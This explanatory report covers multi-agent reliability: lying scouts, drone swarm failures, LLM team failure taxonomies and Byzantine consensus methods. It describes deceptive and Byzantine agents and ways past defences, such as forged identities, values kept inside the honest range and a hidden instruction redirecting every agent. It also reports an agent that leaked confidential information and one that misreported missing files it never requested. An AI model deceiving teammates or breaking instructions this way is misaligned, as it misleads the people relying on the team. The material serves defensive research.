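In the first experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. Three told the truth, and the fourth lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

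Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, including the false ones. The other excluded the liar as soon as its reports contradicted those of two other scouts. When only two scouts disagree, the listener can't tell which one is wrong, but a third report on the same fact can show which.

As the fourth scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. The other three scouts made no mistakes, which made the test easier in one respect than many real situations. In the valley, a contradiction could come from an honest drone with a dirty camera.

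In the second experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts the others lacked, which should have led the group to choose the better one.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36% of the time with the other models, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case, so the reasoning was not too difficult.

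Human groups have a similar problem. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and someone who alone knows a fact may never mention it or may drop it once a consensus has formed. The agents' voting results do not show how often the decisive fact went unmentioned and how often the other agents heard it but gave it too little weight.

Suppose all four relief agents know that the western road is shorter and wider than the eastern one, but only one knows that the western road's bridge has collapsed. The other three recommend the western road based on the same two facts, so counting their votes as three separate pieces of evidence is another form of double counting.

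### Why more suspicion helps in one case and harms in the other

In both experiments, an agent may hear one report that conflicts with what everyone else seems to believe. Being more suspicious of such reports helps against the lying scout, because the lone report is likely to be false, but it hurts when only one member holds the decisive fact, because that member's report is the one the group most needs to believe.

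A simple calculation shows why no single level of suspicion works in both situations. Suppose that an agent ignores lone reports with probability s, that such reports are always false in the first situation and always true in the second, and that the two situations are equally common. The agent then makes the right choice in

½ s + ½ (1 − s) = ½

of cases, whatever the value of s. More suspicion only exchanges one type of mistake for the other. The survival exercises in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* showed a similar trade-off, since the teams that resisted a saboteur also made poor use of their experts.

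An agent can do better by considering whether the others could have checked the report. In the scout experiment, other scouts had reported on some of the same facts and contradicted the liar. The three relief agents that prefer the western road have no information about its bridge, so they have not contradicted the report that it collapsed. An agent could therefore discount a report that several others contradict, but investigate one that nobody else has been able to check.

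Mythos 5 scored about 85% in both experiments, so a model can do well in both. The scores do not show whether it made this distinction. Anthropic says that all the models it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not always evidence, but did not tend to act on this knowledge without prompting.

Anthropic compares the problem with how human institutions make trust conditional. Courts give less weight to testimony from people with an interest in the outcome, but they also protect lone witnesses. Reputation can help too, although an agent with no history has none to lose.

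A deceiver can still exploit an agent that takes unconfirmed reports seriously by lying only about things no other agent has seen. A captured drone could report a collapsed bridge in a part of the valley that it alone had searched, and its message would look the same as an honest one. In Anthropic's experiment, lies were detectable because the scouts' reports overlapped. The drone team would have to create that overlap by sending a second drone to look at the bridge.

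## When do these failures become mission failure?

The damage a failure does depends on what the team has to achieve, and by when. A captured drone's false report of a collapsed bridge does the relief team no harm if no lorry needs that bridge, but it can end the mission if the only road to the hospital crosses it.

### Partial results, broken chains and missed moments

Suppose 20 drones each search one-twentieth of a valley, and four crash at the start. The other 16 still cover 80% of the ground. If the mission is to find survivors, every one they find is a partial success. But if the mission is to confirm that the valley is empty before engineers open a dam, it fails if even one sector goes unsearched.

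A relay chain, by contrast, fails if any drone in it fails. If five drones in a line carry messages from the valley to the base, and each works independently with probability 0.9, the chain works with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. Five search drones with the same reliability would cover 90% of their ground on average.

In Bjerknes and Winfield's terms, searching is parallel work, because any one drone could do the job and the others only speed it up. Relaying is team work, because it needs several drones to act together. Many missions combine the two. If the relay chain breaks, the search drones can keep finding survivors, but the rescuers won't know about them until a drone flies back.

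A short interruption can also make a mission fail if it comes at the wrong time. Suppose bad weather leaves a rescue helicopter only twenty minutes to land, and the drones have to send it the location of a safe landing site. If a jammer blocks their transmissions for those twenty minutes, the mission fails even if the drones recover completely afterwards, whereas the same interruption an hour earlier might have done no harm.

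### Ten drones, twelve drones and one shared cause

Operators can guard against losses by sending spare drones. Suppose a mission needs eight working drones, and each works with probability 0.9. A team of exactly eight succeeds only 43% of the time. The k-out-of-N formula that Bjerknes and Winfield used for their swarm gives the chances for larger teams, with k = 8. If there is also a probability c that one cause, such as a faulty software update, disables every drone at once, the chance of success becomes

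R = (1 − c) × R_independent.

The last column of the table uses c = 5%.

| Drones sent | Success if failures are independent | Success with a 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| 14 | 99.98% | 95.0% |

Adding more drones cannot raise the chance of success above 95%. With twelve drones, the shared cause already accounts for most of the remaining risk. Reducing c from 5% to 2.5% would raise the twelve drones' chance of success to 97.1%.

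Extra drones can raise this ceiling only if the shared cause doesn't affect them. Suppose the operator buys two designs, each with an independent 5% chance of a shared failure. A team with six of each succeeds only 89.9% of the time, which is worse than twelve identical drones, because losing either design leaves at most six. A team with ten of each succeeds 99.1% of the time. Mixing designs therefore helps here only if the team has enough spare drones to complete the mission after losing every drone of one design.

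The value of c is also hard to establish by testing. If c is 5%, 20 trial missions still have a 36% chance of passing without a shared failure. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 missions.

### The robot that holds the others back

These calculations assume that a failed drone simply drops out. Bjerknes and Winfield tested a case in which failed robots stay in the group, using ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that had to travel together to an infrared beacon.

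The robots could not sense the beacon's direction, only whether its light reached them or was blocked by another robot. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in shadow did, which made the whole group drift towards the beacon. To keep the group together, any robot that had not needed to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turned towards the centre of the group, which it estimated from the other robots' infrared flashes.

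Winfield and Nembrini had judged a robot with failed motors more harmful to a swarm than one that had failed completely, and the e-puck trials later measured the difference. A robot that had lost only its motors kept flashing, so the others, following their rule for staying together, moved back towards it.

| Failure | Average time for the rest to break free |
|---|---|
| No hindrance (baseline for comparison) | 328 seconds |
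| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Bjerknes and Winfield ran each case ten times. One robot with dead motors delayed the swarm more than twice as long as a robot that had failed completely, although the times varied widely. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

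A flying drone with dead motors would crash, so this exact failure cannot happen in the air. The nearest equivalent would be a drone that can hover but not advance and keeps broadcasting its position. Neighbours that steer to keep formation could then stay behind with it.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield used the trials to estimate what would happen in larger swarms. In their swarm, speed v falls in proportion to 1/√N as the number of robots N grows, while the swarm's diameter d grows in proportion to √N. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind. The time this takes is therefore

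t = d/(2v) = S × N,

where S is a constant. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape one with dead motors, so S is 87.9 seconds per robot.

The ten-robot swarm always recovered from one motor failure but not from two. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore assumed that a swarm of any size needs 90% of its robots to be working. They also assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from an earlier study of 13 other robots. The probability that a given robot fails while the swarm is breaking free is then

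p = 1 − e^(−t/8 hours).

Putting this p into the k-out-of-N formula gives the following results.

| Robots | Time to break free | Failures the swarm can absorb | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 8 | 0.5% |

The swarm can always absorb the loss of 10% of its robots, but a larger swarm takes longer to break free of failed robots, so a larger share of its robots fail in the meantime. Above about 35 robots, that share exceeds 10% on average, and new failures accumulate faster than the swarm can escape the old ones. Swarms can be larger if their robots fail less often. When Bjerknes and Winfield raised the average time to failure from 8 to 24 hours, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grew from 20 robots to 70.

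The exact numbers are uncertain because the experiments never used more than ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 90% rule may not hold in larger swarms. The model also assumes that every failure is of the worst type. Finally, the result depends on the robots having to stay together. Search drones that each cover their own sector would not hold one another back.

Later work supports the general point that redundancy isn't enough. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, notes that partly failed robots can cause problems that more robots cannot solve. Early repairs may prevent some of these problems. In *Anticipating Degradation*, a method that deals with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm did as well as or better than one that reacts afterwards in almost all cases.

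### When every part works

A team can also fail without any faulty member. Suppose a relay drone is programmed to fly home when its battery falls to 25%, and its replacement is programmed to set out when the relay reports 20%. Both drones follow their rules, but for several minutes neither relays messages. If those minutes fall within the helicopter's landing window, the mission fails even though each drone would pass inspection.

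*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier systems-safety work showing that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar point about language-model agents: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They say this holds even in teams where one organisation controls every agent.

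Such a team loses what Imani and Lan call "coordination integrity", which means that the agents' beliefs are consistent, their messages are credible, and their commitments to one another are stable when they make decisions. They argue that an adversary can erode all three with small disruptions.

According to Imani and Lan, the team may then break down abruptly, without the gradual decline and identifiable faults that engineers usually look for. They conclude that designers need guarantees about the team as well as each agent. In the valley, one such guarantee might be that every sector always has exactly one drone responsible for it.

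Their work is a position paper with no experiment, simulation or incident data, and no way to measure coordination integrity. It therefore cannot show how often missions fail in this way, or whether the breakdown is usually abrupt. Researchers could introduce small differences between the agents' beliefs, check that each agent still behaves correctly given what it believes, and record how the mission success rate changes as the differences grow.

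There is better evidence that teams can fail without an adversary or a faulty agent. In Anthropic's experiment with hidden facts, for example, groups of honest agents often chose the worse option.

### Fourteen ways for a language-model team to fail

The closest thing to a count of such failures comes from teams of language models. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 full records of runs from seven open-source systems, on tasks including programming, mathematics and general assistance. The systems with reported failure rates failed on 41 to 86.7% of their tasks, but the tasks differed too much to compare the systems fairly.

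Six experts first read about 150 traces without a fixed list of failures to look for. From their notes, Cemri and colleagues defined 14 failure modes in three categories. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

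A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a test, it agreed with human labels 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The model also missed 23% of the failures people had marked, so the shares below are estimates.

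| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Repeating completed steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | About 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

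Some sources, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), give slightly different shares of 42, 37 and 21%. These come from an earlier version of the analysis, which used just over 200 traces.

Misalignment between agents is the category closest to what Imani and Lan describe. In one trace, a supervisor agent needed to log in to a phone service. The agent for that service did not pass on the required username format, and the supervisor did not ask for it. The logins kept failing, and the task failed.

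However, the category's 32% share overstates how common this kind of failure is, because the most frequent mode in the category, an agent acting against its own reasoning, can also happen to an agent working alone. Without that mode, the share falls to about 19%. Many of the systems also had a supervisor or a fixed workflow, so they are only indirect evidence about collectives without a centre.

Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both imitate a software company. Successful runs contained failures too. For example, incomplete checks appeared in 10% of both ChatDev's successful runs and its failed ones. Withholding information and not recognising when to stop appeared only in failed runs, so Cemri and colleagues describe them as more "fatal". But judging from the percentages, each system seems to have had only about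 30 runs, so withheld information, which appeared in about 5% of failed runs, may have occurred in just one run of each system.

Changing how a team is organised can improve results without a better model. ChatDev originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25%). It completed 13 (40.6%) when Cemri and colleagues let the agents keep revising until one of them, acting as chief technology officer, confirmed that they had dealt with all the reviews. So some of the failures came from the way the team worked, but 19 tasks still failed. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 failure modes.

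### Do newer models change the picture?

Most of the traces came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Newer models complete more tasks, but they are not always consistent, and an operator with only one chance at a mission needs an agent that succeeds every time. In *Claw-Eval*'s (2026) tests of single agents, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 75.2% in all three. The older Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and 70.8%, so the gap between the two measures grew from 10.0 to 16.1 percentage points with the newer model.

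Better models can also show fewer kinds of failure in a single run. IBM and UC Berkeley looked for the same 14 failure modes in 310 traces of agents handling computer-system incidents. They found an average of 2.6 per trace with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure, although Cemri and colleagues had found it in many successful runs. The tasks may explain the difference, because a program can work even if its reviewer checked it badly, but an agent that wrongly declares an incident resolved will probably stop working on it.

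Which failures are most common depends on how the agents work together. Ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted, but it was one of the two dominant errors in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where agents could consult stronger models.

Adding agents does not necessarily help newer models. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with teams, using small recent models. Using a team had no detectable effect on the number of wrongful changes to records, but failures through inaction or exhaustion increased. On airline tasks, three of the four models passed fewer episodes as a team. Gemini-3-Flash passed 121 episodes as a single agent and 83 as a team.

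Training agents to share information has had modest effects so far. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), this training reduced the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8% to 62.0%, while the share with system-design failures stayed at about 88%. The models were small, so larger ones might respond differently.

The best evidence on current models comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. The agents' interests sometimes conflicted, but 374 of the 488 scenarios were cooperative.

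Agents often failed to contact a colleague unless the task said that the colleague held a missing document. One agent reported that it had not received an expert's report and a data file, but it had never contacted the agents that held them. Lead agents also submitted their work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often as teams grew. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

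These results support the conjecture that better models alone will not remove coordination failures. They do not show whether such failures have become rarer, because Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur, not how often. A direct comparison would require running current models in the seven systems Cemri and colleagues studied.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that an agent can fail even when the result looks successful. In one scenario, a customer's agent and a supplier's agent settled a dispute over poor service for $24,000, and the settlement passed all ten outcome checks. But the supplier's agent had disclosed the cause of the problem despite instructions to keep it confidential. A mission success rate based only on the settlement would count this run as a success for both sides.

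## How many compromised agents can a collective tolerate?

For some tasks, researchers have proved how many compromised agents a collective can tolerate. The best-known limit, just under one third of the agents, applies when all agents must reach the same decision, they cannot sign their messages, and some may tell different neighbours different things. Other assumptions give very different limits.

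### Three drones and one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

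Suppose drone A tells drones B and C whether to land on a roof or wait, and B and C then tell each other what they heard. If C is compromised, it may tell B that A said "wait" when A told both drones to land. A is honest, so B has to land.

Now suppose A is the compromised drone. It tells B to land and C to wait, and C honestly reports "wait" to B. B receives the same messages as before, so it lands again. By the same reasoning, C has to obey the "wait" it received from A, so the two honest drones follow different orders.

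Lamport and colleagues extended this result to larger groups. If a method allowed 3f or fewer agents to tolerate f liars, three generals could each simulate about a third of those agents. One traitor would then control at most f of them, and three generals could tolerate a traitor after all. Since that is impossible, a team of n agents needs

n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of twenty drones can therefore tolerate six compromised drones, and a group of a hundred can tolerate 33, which matches the 33 percent target in DARPA's programme. The same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

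The honest drones in a group of four can agree on an order even if one drone lies. Drone A sends the order to B, C and D, and each of them passes the version it received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of its three versions. If D is the liar, B and C each have two correct versions and one false one, so they follow A's order. If A is the liar, B, C and D are all honest and have the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

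This takes nine messages. With more liars, drones must also relay the reports they receive from each other, so the original method needs about 275 million messages per order for 20 drones and six liars. Later methods need far fewer messages, but guaranteeing exact agreement despite f liars still takes at least f + 1 rounds.

Even then, the drones agree only on what A said, which may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several separate sources for any important input.

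### Paths, signatures and delays

The basic method assumes that every agent can reach every other agent directly. When messages have to pass through other agents, the communication graph also needs a node connectivity of at least 2f + 1. This result is Danny Dolev's, and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses it as a starting point. The six-drone ring has a connectivity of 2, so it cannot tolerate even one liar. Two drones on opposite sides of the ring have two routes between them. If a liar on one route changes a message, the receiver gets two versions and cannot tell which is correct. With a third separate route, the two honest versions would outvote the false one.

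Broken links also reduce the number of compromised agents the team can tolerate. An agent cannot tell a dead link from a faulty neighbour, so each broken link may count as one of the f faults.

Digital signatures remove the one-third limit. If A signs its order to land, C cannot convince B that A said "wait", because C cannot forge A's signature. If A signs two different orders, B and C can compare them, recognise that A is faulty and follow a shared rule, such as waiting. Lamport and colleagues proved that signed messages allow agreement with any number of faulty agents, provided the loyal agents can reach one another without going through a faulty one.

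Signatures do not guarantee a good decision. If 11 of 20 voting drones are compromised and back the same choice, the nine honest drones will all count the same votes and accept that choice.

These methods also need a limit on how long messages can take, so that an agent knows when to stop waiting. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that without such a limit, no deterministic method can guarantee that the working agents will ever reach a decision if even one agent may crash. As with a partition, an agent cannot tell whether another agent has failed or its message is just slow, and some pattern of delays can always keep the team undecided.

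That pattern may be very unlikely unless a jammer deliberately creates it. Designers can get around the theorem by assuming that delays eventually become short enough, or by letting agents make some choices at random. Agents can also keep moving their values closer together without ever making a final decision. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos (2012), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks*, studied this option for networks without synchronised timing.

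### Filtering out extreme values

Three honest agents that had counted 8, 10 and 12 stranded people ended up near a liar's count of 100 because they kept averaging all the values they received. The W-MSR algorithm, which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) presented in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, discards extreme values before averaging. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

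1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the f highest values among those above its own. If there are fewer than f, it discards all of them.
3. It does the same with the lowest values among those below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With f = 1 and equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

| Agent's value | Values received | Discarded | Averaged | New value |
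|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10, 12, 100 | 100 | 8, 10, 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 8, 12, 100 | 8, 100 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| 12 | 8, 10, 100 | 8, 100 | 10, 12 | 11 |

In later rounds the agent at 10 moves to 10.67 and then 10.89, while the other two stay at 11. The team therefore settles at 11, only 1 away from the honest average of 10.

The agents don't need to know which neighbours are lying. If an agent has at most f lying neighbours, at most f of the values it receives can be higher than every honest value, and the agent discards all of those. The same applies to values lower than every honest value. Every value it averages therefore lies within the range of the honest values, so the honest agents' values can never leave their original range.

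That does not guarantee a correct answer, because the honest counts may all be wrong in the same way. A liar can also influence the result within the range. If it had reported 0 instead of 100, the team would have settled at 9.

### When the filter discards the truth

The filter treats an honest agent with unusual information the same way as a liar. Suppose that all four agents are honest. Three have counted 10 people, while the fourth has found another group behind a ridge and counted 40. With f = 1, the other three discard the 40 and stay at 10. The fourth discards one of the 10s and averages its own value with the other two, which gives 20. Over the next two rounds, its value falls to 13.3 and then 11.1, so the team has almost completely lost the discovery.

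If two of the four had counted 40, one of those reports would have passed the filter, and the team would have settled at 25. In general, at least f + 1 agents must observe an unusually high or low value before it can influence an agent that doesn't already hold it, so a team prepared for six liars needs seven witnesses. This is a serious drawback for search drones, which spread out so that each can see something the others cannot.

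Filtering can also prevent agreement when nobody is lying. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a graph that could represent eight drones in two groups of four. Each drone is linked to the rest of its own group and to two drones in the other. Suppose every drone in one group starts with the value 10, every drone in the other starts with 40, and f = 2. Each drone discards both values it receives from the other group, so none ever changes its value.

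These drones meet both classical conditions for tolerating two liars. There are eight drones, one more than the required seven, and the graph has the required connectivity of 5. A method that relays messages along several routes could therefore bring them to agreement. The filter fails because it uses only what each drone hears from its immediate neighbours.

### What r-robustness requires

LeBlanc and colleagues introduced r-robustness to describe graphs that avoid this deadlock. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside its own group. Written in symbols, for every such pair S₁ and S₂ there is an agent i in one of them, S_k, with

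|N_i \ S_k| ≥ r,

where N_i is the set of i's neighbours. In the eight-drone example, no drone has more than two neighbours outside its group, so the graph is not 3-robust. A third outside neighbour would have supplied a value that the filter could not discard.

One well-placed agent may not be enough, because that agent could be a liar. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore also define (r, s)-robustness. For every pair of groups, at least one of these statements must be true:

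- Every agent in S₁ has at least r neighbours outside S₁.
- Every agent in S₂ has at least r neighbours outside S₂.
- The two groups together contain at least s agents that each have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

The graph a team needs depends on where the liars are and whether they can send different values to different neighbours.

| Liars | Graph needed for W-MSR | Strength of the result |
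|---|---|---|
| At most f in the whole team, each sending everyone the same value | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| At most f among any honest agent's neighbours, possibly sending different values to each | (2f + 1)-robust | Sufficient |

The condition in the second row cannot be relaxed to 2f-robustness because, for every f above zero, some 2f-robust graph fails, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022). Some graphs that don't meet the condition may still work.

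If all 20 drones can hear one another, their graph is 10-robust. W-MSR can then tolerate nine compromised drones, provided each sends the same value to everyone. The one-third limit allows only six because it also covers compromised drones that send different values to different drones. A radio broadcast often prevents this, since every drone in range receives the same message.

### Moving drones, wrong guesses and forged identities

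A team's graph may be robust at take-off but not after the drones spread out. Under the (2f + 1) condition, tolerating two compromised drones among any drone's neighbours requires a 5-robust graph. Every drone in such a graph has at least five neighbours, but a drone searching a distant side valley may have only one.

Checking the condition during flight is also difficult. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), verifying (r, s)-robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast as graphs grow. The number of possible pairs of separate groups rises from about 1.7 billion with 20 drones to about 6 billion billion with 40. Designers can instead use layouts known to be robust, or make the drones fly in ways that preserve enough links. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues note in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*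 (2025) that one such flight controller is sensitive to fast movement and unreliable when the starting formation is poor.

The team also has to choose f without knowing how many liars there are. Suppose the three honest agents set f = 1, but there are two liars, both reporting 100. Each honest agent discards one 100 but includes the other in its average, so the honest agents' values jump to between 32 and 41 in the first round and eventually approach 100.

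Setting f too high can prevent agreement. With one liar and f = 2, the agents at 10 and 12 discard every value they receive and keep their own. The agent at 8 gradually moves to 10, but the agent at 12 stays where it is, so the team never agrees.

Larger teams with many links have more room to overestimate the number of liars. In one test by Anand and Pappas, 15 honest language-model agents used a similar filter with f = 6 when there were actually zero, two or four liars. The honest agents agreed in all ten trials of each case. But it didn't matter which number they chose, so discarding useful observations did no harm in this test.

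Forged identities make any choice of f unreliable, because f counts identities. If a team of 20 has set f = 6, one captured drone that poses as seven can overwhelm the filter. Increasing f helps only up to a point. With 19 honest drones and k false identities, exact agreement without signatures requires

19 + k ≥ 3k + 1, or k ≤ 9.

A single machine with ten identities would exceed the limit.

Ballotta and colleagues use physical properties of the radio signal to help each robot judge which transmissions to trust. A robot stays close to its own starting value at first, then relies more on its neighbours as evidence about them accumulates. Their proofs allow any number of malicious robots if the signal evidence is right on average. That assumption seems more plausible for forged identities than for a captured drone that uses its own radio. They tested the method on simulated platoons of cars.

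### Robots that must gather at one point

Robots can also mislead one another by moving. In the gathering problem, all honest robots must reach one point and stay there, whatever the Byzantine robots do. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (Frei, Sudo and Wada, 2026) studies robots that have no memory and no shared compass. They take turns in a fixed order, and each can see where all the others are.

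The ToMax algorithm sends each robot to the most crowded point. If there is a tie, the robot moves to one of the tied points other than its own. If one robot is Byzantine, then after it and the next honest robot have acted, one point is more crowded than any other. The remaining honest robots all go there before the Byzantine robot gets another turn.

With more Byzantine robots, one of them may act between two groups of honest robots and change which point is most crowded. A group of more than 2f honest robots with consecutive turns can overcome this. When it moves to a point together, that point gains a lead of more than 2f robots, and each Byzantine move can reduce the lead by at most two. Frei and colleagues used this to prove that ToMax works whenever

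n ≥ 4f².

The table compares this guarantee with an earlier one that requires n ≥ 3f + 1 for robots that all move at the same time.

| Robots | Proven tolerance when all move together | Proven tolerance of ToMax when they take turns | ToMax cannot tolerate more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| 400 | 133 | 10 | 133 |

The true limit of ToMax lies somewhere between the last two columns, but nobody knows where. Another algorithm might do better, but no algorithm for robots that take turns can tolerate half of the team being Byzantine. The proof also assumes that robots can count exactly how many others are at each point and always complete their moves, which would be hard for drones in a storm.

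A small change in the order of turns can remove the guarantee. Suppose two honest robots are at point P, two are at point Q, and one Byzantine robot gets two turns per cycle. It moves to P just before the pair there acts, and to Q just before the other pair acts. Each pair is then at the most crowded point whenever it acts, so neither moves. Frei and colleagues used this example to disprove a 2006 paper's claim that the same strategy works under any fair order in which robots act one at a time.

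Lamport and colleagues warned that informal reasoning about these algorithms is especially prone to errors like this. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the proof for W-MSR by computer and found several missing steps, as well as imprecise wording in the main theorem.

### Can language-model agents agree on a number?

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave teams of language-model agents a simple consensus task. Each honest agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the team had 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. A run ended early if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

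Without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. A fixed rule could have solved the task in one round, for example by having every agent announce its number and adopt the lowest. Teams using the model Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

When the instructions warned that saboteurs (Byzantine agents) might exist, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though no saboteurs were present.

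Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. The teams mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result. With four Byzantine agents, the eight honest agents made up exactly two thirds of the team, so all eight had to vote to stop if the Byzantine agents refused. The Byzantine agents could not send different messages to different agents, so the experiment did not test the behaviour that makes the Byzantine generals problem so hard.

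Anand and Pappas ran a similar test with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. In theory such a team can tolerate seven Byzantine agents, but it often failed to reach agreement when there were far fewer. With two Byzantine agents, it succeeded in one of ten trials. When software removed the extreme values before the honest agents saw them, the team succeeded in all ten.

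The filter kept working even with more Byzantine agents than the theory allows. These agents had instructions to push the others towards very high or very low numbers, which are the values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a more sophisticated adversary could avoid the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

### When the answers are not numbers

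An agent cannot sort repair plans or mathematical arguments from lowest to highest. It can have a model score them, but a compromised agent might do the scoring. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested this threat with Byzantine evaluators that gave full marks to answers from Byzantine agents and zero to answers from honest agents. Their system combines scores from several evaluators and limits the effect of extreme ones. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, argue that the system becomes unreliable when the evaluators' scores vary widely.

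In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to f of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, then revises its answer using the rest. Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence.

In one comparison, four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversarial ones were given problems from HMMT-25, a mathematics competition. Before communicating, the honest agents solved every problem. After six rounds, their accuracy had fallen to 93% with the new method, and to 10% with the confidence-based method because the adversaries always claimed complete confidence.

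Three liars in a team of seven exceed the one-third limit, but this does not contradict the theorem, because an agent can check a mathematical answer against the problem, whereas B could not check what A had told C. Lee and colleagues also do not guarantee that the agents will agree.

The honest agents would still have done slightly better by ignoring one another. In tests with weaker models, communication was more useful. On the MATH-500 benchmark, with all agents connected, the new method raised the accuracy of the weaker honest agents from 42% to 55% and that of the stronger ones from 68% to 72%.

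The adversaries in these experiments only repeated a weak model's answers and did not write false arguments designed to get high scores. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

### Why the proofs do not carry over automatically

The bound n ≥ 3f + 1 means that a method exists that guarantees agreement if every honest agent follows it exactly. An agent instructed to "propose a value that helps reach consensus" is not following such a method, so its failure to agree does not contradict the theorem.

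Adding a filter does not fully restore the guarantee either. The proof for W-MSR requires agents to use a fixed rule to average the values left after filtering, but in Anand and Pappas's experiment the language model still chose the next number. Ordinary code could do the averaging instead, and the proof would then cover the number but not the reasoning that produced each agent's first estimate.

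An honest agent that misreads its instructions also counts towards f. Suppose each of 20 agents independently has a 10% chance of failing to follow the protocol. The chance that more than six fail is about 0.2%. If each agent's chance of failing is 30%, that figure rises to 39%, even without an attack.

Agents that use the same model are also likely to fail together. If one hidden instruction redirected all 20, no value of f would protect the team.

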